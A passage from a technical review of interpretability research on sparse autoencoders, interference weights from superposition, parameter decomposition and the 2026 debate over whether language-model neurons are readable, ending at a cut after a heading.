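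Some of these near-duplicates divide one direction between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call *feature sharding*. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "their" and "whose". In a sample, they fired 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one to the activations had nearly the same effect on the model's output. A list that includes both latents arguably counts the same thing twice.

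### A theory in which the list exists

Peng and colleagues make the most developed case that there is one correct list of features. They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K out of M *atomic features*, and that the features' directions have little enough redundancy that one can recover the features from the vector. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely.

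Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can reproduce the vectors exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must sometimes use at least 2K of them, and one with the same M and K has to be the same dictionary. (The theorem leaves room for larger dictionaries that also use K at a time.)

The assumption about strengths explains why the theorem seems to rule out what Leask and colleagues described for the coloured shapes, where nine latents used one at a time are sparser than six used two at a time. If the strengths of "blue" and "square" vary independently, their sums fill part of a plane, but a single "blue square" latent can only produce vectors along one line. It is exact only if the two strengths always rise and fall together. A real SAE doesn't have to be exact, though, so it may use one latent where an exact reconstruction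 would need two.

Peng and colleagues therefore also prove a result for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately right. An SAE with m latents, at most K of them active at a time, and a loss close to the best possible recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. Larger SAEs should find the same common features and add rarer ones. The guarantee is weak, and SAEs recovered many more features in simulations than it covers. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the result guarantees recovery of only about √m features, or roughly 360 for 131,072 latents, ignoring constants.

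Hierarchies survive in this theory, although Dorrell proved that an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty can't preserve a strict hierarchy. The L1 penalty applies to all activation, while this theory doesn't penalize the first K active features. But the theory determines only which inputs make the parent and child fire, so the directions in a hierarchy aren't unique, even with atomic features. One can subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's and raise the parent's activation to compensate, without changing anything else.

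The researchers tested three predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector:

- Latents in small SAEs should persist in larger ones. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE up to 131,072.
- SAEs trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation.
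- General latents lost to splitting should return. A latent for the prefix "a" fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of four longer prefixes (such as "ab") in the smallest SAE. With 2,048 latents, it fired on only 24% to 39% for three of them. With 131,072, it was back above 93% for all four.

In the third result, the larger SAEs also had more active latents, and when the researchers gave the smaller ones the same number, the dip disappeared. General latents may go missing mainly because too few latents are active, rather than because there are too few overall. This would also explain the fused latents in large SAEs that allow only a few to be active. The explanation is promising, but Peng and colleagues haven't yet tested it on residual streams or MLP layers, where the evidence against canonical units comes from.

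### From "not found" to "not there"

Paulo and Belrose draw a fairly sceptical conclusion from the disagreement between seeds. They regard an SAE's latents as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and compare finding features to cutting a space into categories, which one can always cut again. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) questions on philosophical grounds whether the latents are basic units of meaning. A network could still have basic units of computation that don't correspond to units of meaning.

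Despite what their title might suggest, Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes of SAE and choosing the one that suits the task. Their own tests support this advice, because the effect of size differed between datasets when they used the single best latent to classify texts. But the advice makes sense whether or not canonical units exist, just as a biologist may reasonably study organs for one purpose and cells for another without denying that there are cells.

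SAEs' failure to find canonical units doesn't show that there are none. Several SAE designs missed most of the features that Korznikov and colleagues had built into artificial data. Paulo and Belrose themselves attribute the disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and a loss can have many local optima whether or not there is a correct dictionary.

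Gerasimov and colleagues built an example that closely resembles the real results. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions: 80 had unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the SAEs found the region they lay in. In GPT-2, the unstable latents of different SAEs also occupied much the same subspace, but its effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, so it only loosely resembles a plane.

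Even if SAEs agreed completely, that would not show they had found the correct features, because they might just share a preference for fused latents. But if we blame every failure on the method, no result could count against the features. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by committing to predictions, for example that matches should persist as SAEs grow. If SAEs with enough active latents kept diverging on a residual stream, that would be evidence against their theory.

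There may also be a correct list in which some entries aren't single directions. The circle of weekdays could be such an entry, since any pair of axes in its plane describes it equally well. Training with different seeds would then produce different latents within the same plane, as it did for the 20 hidden features, but here there would be no true directions to miss. One way to distinguish the cases is to look at inputs on which only one feature in the plane is active. Their vectors should form 20 clusters if there are 20 true directions, and spread around the circle if there are none. Gerasimov and colleagues tried a version of this on their artificial data, using what remained of each vector after removing the stable latents' contributions, and partly recovered the hidden features.

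## Superposition in the weights: connections that do no useful work

Someone with a correct and complete list of the features in every layer of a network would still have to work out how the features affect one another. In InceptionV1, researchers did this by reading the weights between features, and found that window and wheel detectors feed a car detector. This is harder in a transformer, where features reach later layers through the residual stream. The residual stream has fewer dimensions than there are features, so some connections in the weights exist only because two features' directions happen to overlap.

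If an earlier feature writes the direction d into the stream and a later feature reads along the direction r, the strength of their connection is r·d. If a weight matrix W lies between them, it is r·Wd. Elhage and colleagues named this number a *virtual weight* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is the product of the network's parameters along the path, not a parameter itself.

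Take a feature for French text and a feature for chess, with directions f and c of length 1 and a dot product of 0.1. In a later layer, one feature should make "le" more likely in French text, and another should make "knight" more likely in text about chess. If each later feature reads along the direction of the earlier feature it needs, the virtual weights are:

| | Makes "le" more likely | Makes "knight" more likely |
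|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 0.1 | 1 |

Whenever the chess feature is active at strength 5, it pushes the "le" feature up by 0.5, which serves no useful purpose. With only two features, the network could avoid this by having the "le" feature read along (f − 0.1c)/0.99, which would give it exactly 1 from French text and 0 from chess. This fix can't work for every feature once there are more features than dimensions. A table of virtual weights that passes through m dimensions has rank at most m. A table for n features with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has rank n, so no choice of directions can produce it when n is larger than m.

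Researchers call the unwanted entries *interference weights*. A reader can't pick them out by size, because useful weights can be just as small. For example, recipes contain more French than most text does, so a network might well learn a useful weight of 0.1 from a cooking feature to the "le" feature. That is the same size as the unwanted weight from the chess feature.

### Two definitions

Anthropic's researchers have defined interference weights in two ways. One goes back to a note by Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), which introduced the term *weight superposition*. Olah imagined a larger network with a separate dimension for every feature, and called its weights the *ideal weights*. Each ideal weight contributes a matrix that reads one feature's direction and writes another's, and the real network's weight matrix is roughly the sum of these contributions. An interference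 weight is the difference between a virtual weight and the ideal one. For chess and "le", the virtual weight is 0.1 and the ideal weight is 0, so the interference weight is 0.1.

The interference between two ideal weights depends on the features at both ends. If one weight connects feature i to feature j and the other connects k to l, the interference is proportional to the overlap between i and k times the overlap between j and l. If both overlaps are 0.1, the product is 0.01. If the two weights start from the same feature, the first overlap is 1 and the product is 0.1. Olah also noticed that interference between weights can be useful, whereas interference between features always seemed harmful.

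The other definition uses the loss. A virtual weight is useful if removing it alone makes the network's predictions worse, and it is an interference weight otherwise. The two definitions give different results when a useful weight has the wrong size. If the ideal weight is 0.05 and the virtual weight is 0.15, the first definition counts 0.10 of it as interference, while the second classifies the whole weight as either useful or interference.

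Neither definition is practical for a large model. The first requires training the larger network to find the ideal weights. The second requires testing every pair of features, and ten million features make 100 trillion pairs.

### A toy model with known answers

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) compares the definitions using the network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. That network compresses its features into a few dimensions and then reconstructs them, so its virtual weights are the entries of WᵀW. The ideal weights for reconstruction are 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features.

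The setup had 100 features and 20 dimensions, with each feature active 2% of the time. If the 100 directions have length 1, the squared virtual weights must sum to at least 100²/20 = 500. The useful weights contribute 100, so the interference weights contribute at least 400, although a typical interference weight has a magnitude of only about 0.2.

The researchers trained a second network from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they compared matching latents from two transformers, which suggests that real models have interference weights too.

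In this toy model, the useful weights are mostly larger than the interference weights, but in the one-layer transformer, the base64 latent's sensible and senseless output weights overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced the overlap with a harder task, in which the network had to apply a sparse random matrix to 128 features using 16 dimensions. When the sizes overlap, ignoring all weights below a cutoff would discard useful weights and keep interference. Measures that account for how often and how strongly the network uses a connection looked more promising for keeping the most important weights.

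Olah and colleagues also found a problem with the assumption that ideal weights add together. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, pointing in opposite directions, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough, but adding the two ideal weights of 2 would give 4. They suspect that weights sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum, in which case the usual methods for undoing compression won't recover the ideal weights.

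The researchers call the note very preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in all of it. They are also unsure how much interference weights matter for safety. These weights affect what a model computes and may be one cause of its vulnerability to adversarial inputs. The researchers think it likely that one can mostly ignore them when checking a model's alignment, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

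### How much interference a computation can survive

A network can give correct answers despite interference. Theorists have used a simple task to study how much interference a network can tolerate. The network is given many features, each either on or off, and must determine for every pair whether both are on.

Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed how to check every pair of features with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are on. Averaging the neurons connected to both members of a pair shows whether both are on. Other active features also set off some of these neurons, but the average is close to the right answer if few features are on at once. The number of neurons in the proof includes the factor (log₂ n)⁸, which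 is about 25 billion for a million features, so the proof shows that the design can work but doesn't establish how wide a real layer would have to be.

Training can produce something similar, as in the network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained to minimize the fourth power of the error. When they moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), the output switched to the other feature in every pair they tested.

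Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, calculated how wide the shared vector must be if the features have random directions. To check whether both features in a pair are on, one adds their readings. Without interference the sum would be 0, 1 or 2, so a natural rule is to answer "both" above 1.5. With a million features, ten of them on, the paper's formula gives a required width of about 2,190 for every answer to be right with high probability. Using the best threshold lowers this to about 1,370. That threshold is closer to 2, because vastly more pairs could cause a false alarm than could be missed.

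If the average number of errors must instead be close to zero, the two widths rise to about 2,580 and 1,520. This is because errors come in bunches. An unusually high reading for one absent feature can cause errors in every pair that contains it. Such readings are rare, but each can produce so many errors that the average stays high.

Li and colleagues need only 1,370 dimensions for the roughly 500 billion pairs of a million features because they count only the shared vector and give every pair its own readout unit. Their result does not contradict the limit of about m²/log m outputs that Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), because Adler and Shavit count the neurons and parameters that do the computing.

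A network also doesn't necessarily use every answer that can be read from it. Shi and colleagues point out that Hänni's group proved that even some random networks contain readable answers for every pair. Finding out which connections matter requires looking at their effect on the output.

### Interference in a small language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) did this for a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, 1,024 neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out the normalization steps that most transformers have, so that every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

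The model correctly predicts that "E" follows "ACETYLCHOLIN", whose last token is "IN". But the largest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The attention layer raises the score of "ely" most, and the MLP layer raises the score of "ATION" most. The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from every path.

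To study all such connections, the researchers replaced the MLP layer's neurons with the 4,096 latents of a transcoder. They then rewrote the model's 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. They scored each virtual weight for *effectiveness*, which is how much it changes the model's predictions, and defined its *helpfulness* as how much the loss rises when they remove it.

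For a weight of size w from a token to a possible next token j, the effectiveness is

½w² × average of s²p_j(1 − p_j),

where s is 1 when the first token is present and 0 otherwise, and p_j is the probability that the model gives to j. A weight of 1 scores 0.08 if its source is always present and p_j is 20%, but only 0.00005 if p_j is 0.01%. The connection to "utions" is large but scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective connections from "IN", because other paths keep "utions" improbable. It is also harmful, since a positive weight towards a token that never comes next can only take probability away from tokens that do. When the researchers sorted the connections from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

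Large virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For a latent that responded to Chinese text, the largest ones pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. But for one that responded to the ends of French words, they pointed to Arabic script. A third latent, which fired on line breaks in computer code, got its largest inputs from the token's position in the text. These meant very little, because the attention layer supplied nearly equal inputs of the opposite sign.

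Across the whole model, the most effective weights were nearly all helpful, while lower-ranked weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the 70% of weights with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss, originally 3.38, by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Cutting the number of weights to roughly the number of parameters in the original model seriously damaged performance.

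The researchers had hoped that removing interference would leave a small set of weights that people could read. They measured the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens to estimate how small that set could be. About 48% were helpful on average, which would be well over 100 million weights overall. Most of these help very little, and the most helpful 2.4% of the sample provides 90% of the total helpfulness. That share would still be about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

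The harmful weights in the sample raised the model's loss only about a thirteenth as much as the helpful ones lowered it, so interference makes the weights harder to read without making this model much worse. Some of the helpful weights are probably not connections the model learned. About 55% of the weights with any measurable effect were helpful, which is close to what we would expect if most of them were accidental overlaps and some of those happened to be useful. The loss-based definition can't distinguish a useful accidental overlap from a learned connection, though the definition based on ideal weights could, at least in principle.

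Turner and colleagues attribute the large number of helpful weights mainly to the units they chose. The model may group tokens by language or part of speech, in which case a few connections between groups would replace thousands between tokens. This is plausible, but until someone finds such units, it is equally possible that the model has no such short description.

Unlike splitting or absorption, a case like "utions" has the advantage of not depending on an SAE, because both ends of the connection are tokens, which nobody has to discover. The direct connections between tokens form a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers that passes through 256 dimensions, so the argument about rank applies to them just as it does to features. Someone who saw a strong connection from "IN" to "utions" without knowing about superposition would probably have looked for a rule that the model had learned. The concept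 lets researchers ask whether the connection is instead a by-product of limited space, and measure the loss to find out. Dictionaries of latents become necessary for studying connections inside the MLP layer, and for the larger question of whether some set of units would make the useful weights few enough to read.

### Looking for parts in the weights

*Parameter decomposition* looks for meaningful parts directly in a network's weights, rather than first finding features and then reading the connections between them. It aims to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents this as a possible solution to feature splitting and to the difficulty of defining a feature, because the basic unit is a mechanism rather than a feature.

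The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which the interpretability company Goodfire introduced in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026). VPD splits each weight matrix into *subcomponents*, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can describe mechanisms in superposition. A second network estimates each subcomponent's importance for each token, from 0 to 1.

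VPD treats subcomponents as unimportant only if they can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Suppose two subcomponents cancel each other, like the two inputs from position in the line-break latent. Removing both doesn't change the output, but removing only one does, so VPD has to count both as important. Testing every combination is infeasible, so during training VPD tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

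This requirement should also prevent splitting. An SAE can replace one general latent with ten narrow ones and use one at a time. If VPD split a mechanism this way, it would have to mark the other nine parts as unimportant, and the output would have to stay correct even with all nine switched on, but the extra parts would make the output far too large.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. Shi and colleagues report that the number in regular use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000 when VPD was given between half and four times as many subcomponents. The number of active latents in transcoders, by contrast, grew with dictionary size. VPD's stable count is the best evidence so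 far that a decomposition can determine its own number of parts, though it comes from one small language model and a few even simpler models.

The decomposition is less accurate than one would like. The original model has a loss of 2.71. The loss is 2.72 with all the subcomponents switched on, but 2.94 with only those that have any importance for the token. Some combinations of the other subcomponents also can't be removed without changing the predictions. A search of 20 steps for the most damaging combination changed the predictions moderately (a KL divergence of 0.8), while a search of 320 steps changed them drastically (40.2). The researchers argue that complete robustness to such searches wouldn't be desirable, but the decomposition is still far from having the property that is supposed to rule out splitting.

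Many subcomponents were easy to interpret. One in an attention layer responded to the word "it", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Most of the subcomponents that control where attention goes were spread over several attention heads, which earlier studies had usually treated as separate units. Once the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders on a test where a language model had to spot the odd one out among a subcomponent's examples.

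This may not carry over to other models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that VPD's interpretability scores were close to chance on larger models, even with the same kind of cutoff. According to a comment in the forum discussion of VPD, the method would also struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were active on every token. Dense latents raise the same difficulty for SAEs.

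A different approach is to train a network whose weights are easier to read. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) did this by forcing the vast majority of weights to be zero. Turner and colleagues describe a trade-off in this approach between capability and interpretability. They also cite a replication by Drori, who found that the resulting circuits can misrepresent what the model computes even when they are small and easy to understand.

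Parameter decomposition doesn't remove interference weights. When one subcomponent writes to the residual stream and a later one reads from it, their connection is a virtual weight, and Turner and colleagues expect the same kind of interference there. Bushnaq and colleagues note that superposition makes many subcomponents respond to activations that have no important effect on the output, so they measure response and importance separately. One could check whether those importance values separate useful connections from interference on a network with known ideal weights, such as the toy models of interference. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has yet tested this separation against a known answer.

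## The dispute of 2026 over whether neurons were readable all along

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition because they had mostly given up on reading neurons one at a time. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up too soon. He works at Goodfire, which developed VPD, and he helped create the view he now rejects. In 2019 he and Olah found the car circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition.

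He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. He claims that superposition was the wrong explanation for the unreadable neurons of InceptionV1, and that people can now understand most neurons in language models, including models with trillions of parameters. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Rereading the cat, the car and the dogs

Olah and colleagues had observed that InceptionV1's car feature was spread across neurons that mostly detected dogs, and they interpreted this as a way to save neurons. That explanation requires some later neuron to recover the car feature from the mixture, as the toy model's readout does. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he attributes the connections to ordinary generalization and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published example.

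If he is right about the weights, the circuit was never an example of superposition, because a network gains nothing by storing a feature that no later neuron uses. That would remove the founding example of superposition but not the argument in *Toy Models*, which relies on separate experiments.

He also thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have, according to a news article from Newsroom America (2026). Olah and colleagues had looked for a common element in that neuron's visualizations and found none. One could test his explanation by showing the neuron V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, much as the researchers once tested the curve detectors by rotating images of curves. This would be more informative than looking at more pictures, which probably won't settle the question because one can find some shared shape in almost any two sets of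 photographs.

InceptionV1's last layer had been the most discouraging, because almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and weak tools, which made those layers look worse than they were. He retrained the network with architectural changes that others had since introduced to help deep networks learn. He kept the size and training data the same, but 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were now easy to interpret.

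He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions did not combine unrelated things. They had more general neurons, such as one car neuron for many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

This experiment seems to be his best evidence about InceptionV1, because superposition would lead us to expect a different result. When the toy model has too few dimensions, it packs together features that rarely occur at the same time, whatever they mean, so the smallest networks should have had the most arbitrary mixtures. But the result may not carry over to language models. Superposition is useful for rare features, and an image classifier gains little from representing anything as rare as the names of minor public figures, which language models do store.

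### How one neuron could acquire several meanings

Cammarata calls his alternative *recursive generalization*. During training, a neuron comes to respond to more things, with each new trigger building on an earlier one. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and eventually also to the full phrase "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers with no obvious connection and call it polysemantic.

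The idea goes back to a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons*, a 2021 paper he worked on, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training. He has since retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They too had expanded to related concepts in ways that made sense.

Superposition and recursive generalization both produce neurons with several meanings, but different sets of meanings. Under superposition, the things that share a neuron should rarely occur together and needn't be related. Under recursive generalization, a chain of related meanings should connect them, and the links should appear one after another in copies of the network saved during training. What makes a neuron polysemantic is therefore close to being a question that can be stated, at least for models whose training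 history is available.

The claim that real neurons grow in a special way still needs a baseline, because a chain with enough links can connect almost anything. For example, cars have drivers, a driver is also a golf club, and golf courses have grass. To support the claim, one would have to show that people judge a real neuron's successive meanings to be more closely related than randomly chosen ones.

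Both explanations could be partly right. A network with too few neurons might reuse an existing neuron for a related concept. If later layers need to distinguish the two concepts, the same interference occurs as in the toy model, however sensible the pairing was.

### Ninety percent of what?

Cammarata's best-known figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, and they count *neuron poles*. Most current language models use gated neurons, which have two sets of incoming weights, g and u. The activation is

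a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor is close to zero when g·x is far below zero, so it acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on u·x, and the neuron adds its output vector to the residual stream either forwards or backwards. Its positive side is one pole and its negative side is the other.

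He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related ones. About another 7% have two related functions, and he and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. They found similar results in much larger models, such as Kimi K3.

Earlier work found far fewer interpretable neurons. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 for interpretability, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata himself started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have improved since, but the standards also differ.

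Cammarata acknowledges how much the figure depends on choices, above all on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether each neuron responds to a single concept depends on what one counts as a single concept. The same question arises with similar idioms in two languages, which could be counted together or separately.

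The tools make mistakes too. One of them reported unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text. It missed that the neuron often detected when the next word would be "boat". He examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. He was willing to leave out the overall number, but early reviewers felt they needed one.

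If poles are counted separately, a neuron that responded to dogs on its positive side and to tax law on its negative side would count as two clean poles. Yet storing two features in opposite directions along one axis is the simplest example of superposition in the toy model. A reader can easily separate the two features by sign, so the count is a reasonable measure of readability, but it is a worse measure of how much superposition there is.

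Focusing on strong activations raises a similar problem. Elhage and colleagues trained neurons to compute absolute values, and many of the neurons looked cleaner than they were when judged by their strongest activations. How much this matters in a language model depends on whether the weak activations have any effect.

### Removing the weak activations

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router chooses which blocks of neurons (the experts) process each token, while one shared expert processes every token. In each layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations for each token and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

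That is a small effect, given how much is discarded in every layer. For comparison, replacing GPT-2 large's activations with the reconstructions of Levinson's ordinary SAE raised the model's loss by 2.5%, though the two models are very different. The result suggests that whatever the weak activations represent has only a modest effect on the model's predictions of ordinary text. It doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are useless, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on another.

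Soon afterwards, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether this holds across models. It measured how many neurons per token each of 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep for loss to rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose in all four families of ordinary (dense) models.

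| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from how the test defines success. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute amount and a stricter requirement. Even so, explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma model to this accuracy would require considering 286,000 neurons, which makes the whole computation hard to follow even if each has a single clear meaning. The neuron count is little evidence for or against the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study.

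The group also found that Goodfire's figure looks less impressive after including the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the neurons together reduces this to 12% within the same limit.

The group also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models seemed unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. When the group sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity comes from sorting the tokens beforehand. The group hasn't checked Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it is processing.

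### Circuits made of neurons

A network may need many neurons for its full prediction but very few for one particular decision. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. (Aryaman Arora is not the Arora who studied word senses.) After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

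The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to estimate how much each neuron affected the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. They kept the neurons with the largest effects, replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Their main measure was

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_model − D_none),

where D is the average score difference with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, or with the whole model intact. A circuit that does the whole job has a faithfulness of 1. They also did the reverse, removing only the circuit, to check whether the rest of the model could still choose the right verb.

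About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used an MLP layer's outputs instead of its neurons' activations. The outputs go into the residual stream, whose axes have no special meaning, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger. The researchers closed the remaining gap with a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect.

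This doesn't conflict with the finding about the 286,000 neurons in Gemma. A test of "are" against "is" doesn't measure anything else the model has to predict, including the topic, the style and thousands of other words. Replacing a neuron with its average also disrupts the model less than setting it to zero.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". When they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer.

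Changing the activation of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions.

The circuit for Dallas makes sense, but the researchers chose its neurons because their descriptions made sense, so the other 234 are the harder test of whether neurons are readable. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that someone needs to find a principled way to group them.

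### Descriptions that predict

Researchers used to interpret a neuron by collecting the examples that activated it most strongly and describing them, a procedure that could hardly fail. Tigges and colleagues began by listing results that would have counted against them. Neurons might rarely have had identifiable roles, they might have responded strongly to inputs that no short description could cover, or their descriptions might have been too imprecise to predict when they fire.

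To find a neuron's roles, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar cases into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

The word "related" still leaves much room for interpretation. For example, one neuron for Colorado had a rare mode for tornadoes. Because "Colorado" and "tornado" share an ending, this could be seen as the neuron extending to something related or as two unrelated meanings.

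AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Using only the description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. When a neuron was removed, putting its predicted activations into the network repaired 73% of the damage that such a repair could fix. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

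The last test is the most convincing, because it requires a description to work on text that nobody had seen. The 95% result is less demanding, because it is much easier to tell a passage about the Titanic from random text than from a passage about another shipwreck. The second comparison would show whether the description is precise.

Another objection concerns the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that people wanted interpretability largely to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the descriptions on random nonsense, new patterns the model must learn from the prompt, strange tokens that make models malfunction, and prompts designed to get around safety training. It also suggests comparing the explanation with what one could have predicted from reading the prompt alone. These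 are fair requests. The explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021, and a neuron that does one thing in ordinary text might do another in text written to confuse the model.

### Judging a neuron by what it writes

Shone and Dunlap, working with Anthropic, look at a neuron's output rather than what makes it fire. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream, whatever makes it fire. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron in layer 28 fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic by the usual definition, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. An automatically generated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name.

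They read such vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one matrix per layer, which translates a vector into the concepts it represents. Anthropic has since reported that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and has published a version that mostly discards them.

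Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure and the older reports of polysemantic neurons are about different questions, so both can be right. The John neuron also shows why a network might combine unrelated inputs even when it doesn't need to save space. If both inputs should produce the same output, sharing a neuron causes no interference. This wouldn't explain a neuron whose inputs should produce different outputs, as in the example by Bricken and colleagues in which each feature predicts its own next token.

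The choice also matters in practice, because a detector depends on what makes a neuron fire, while steering depends on what the neuron writes. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested both uses. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE latents had also done worse than trained probes, but neurons don't require training a dictionary first. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

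### Superposition in the stream but not in the neurons

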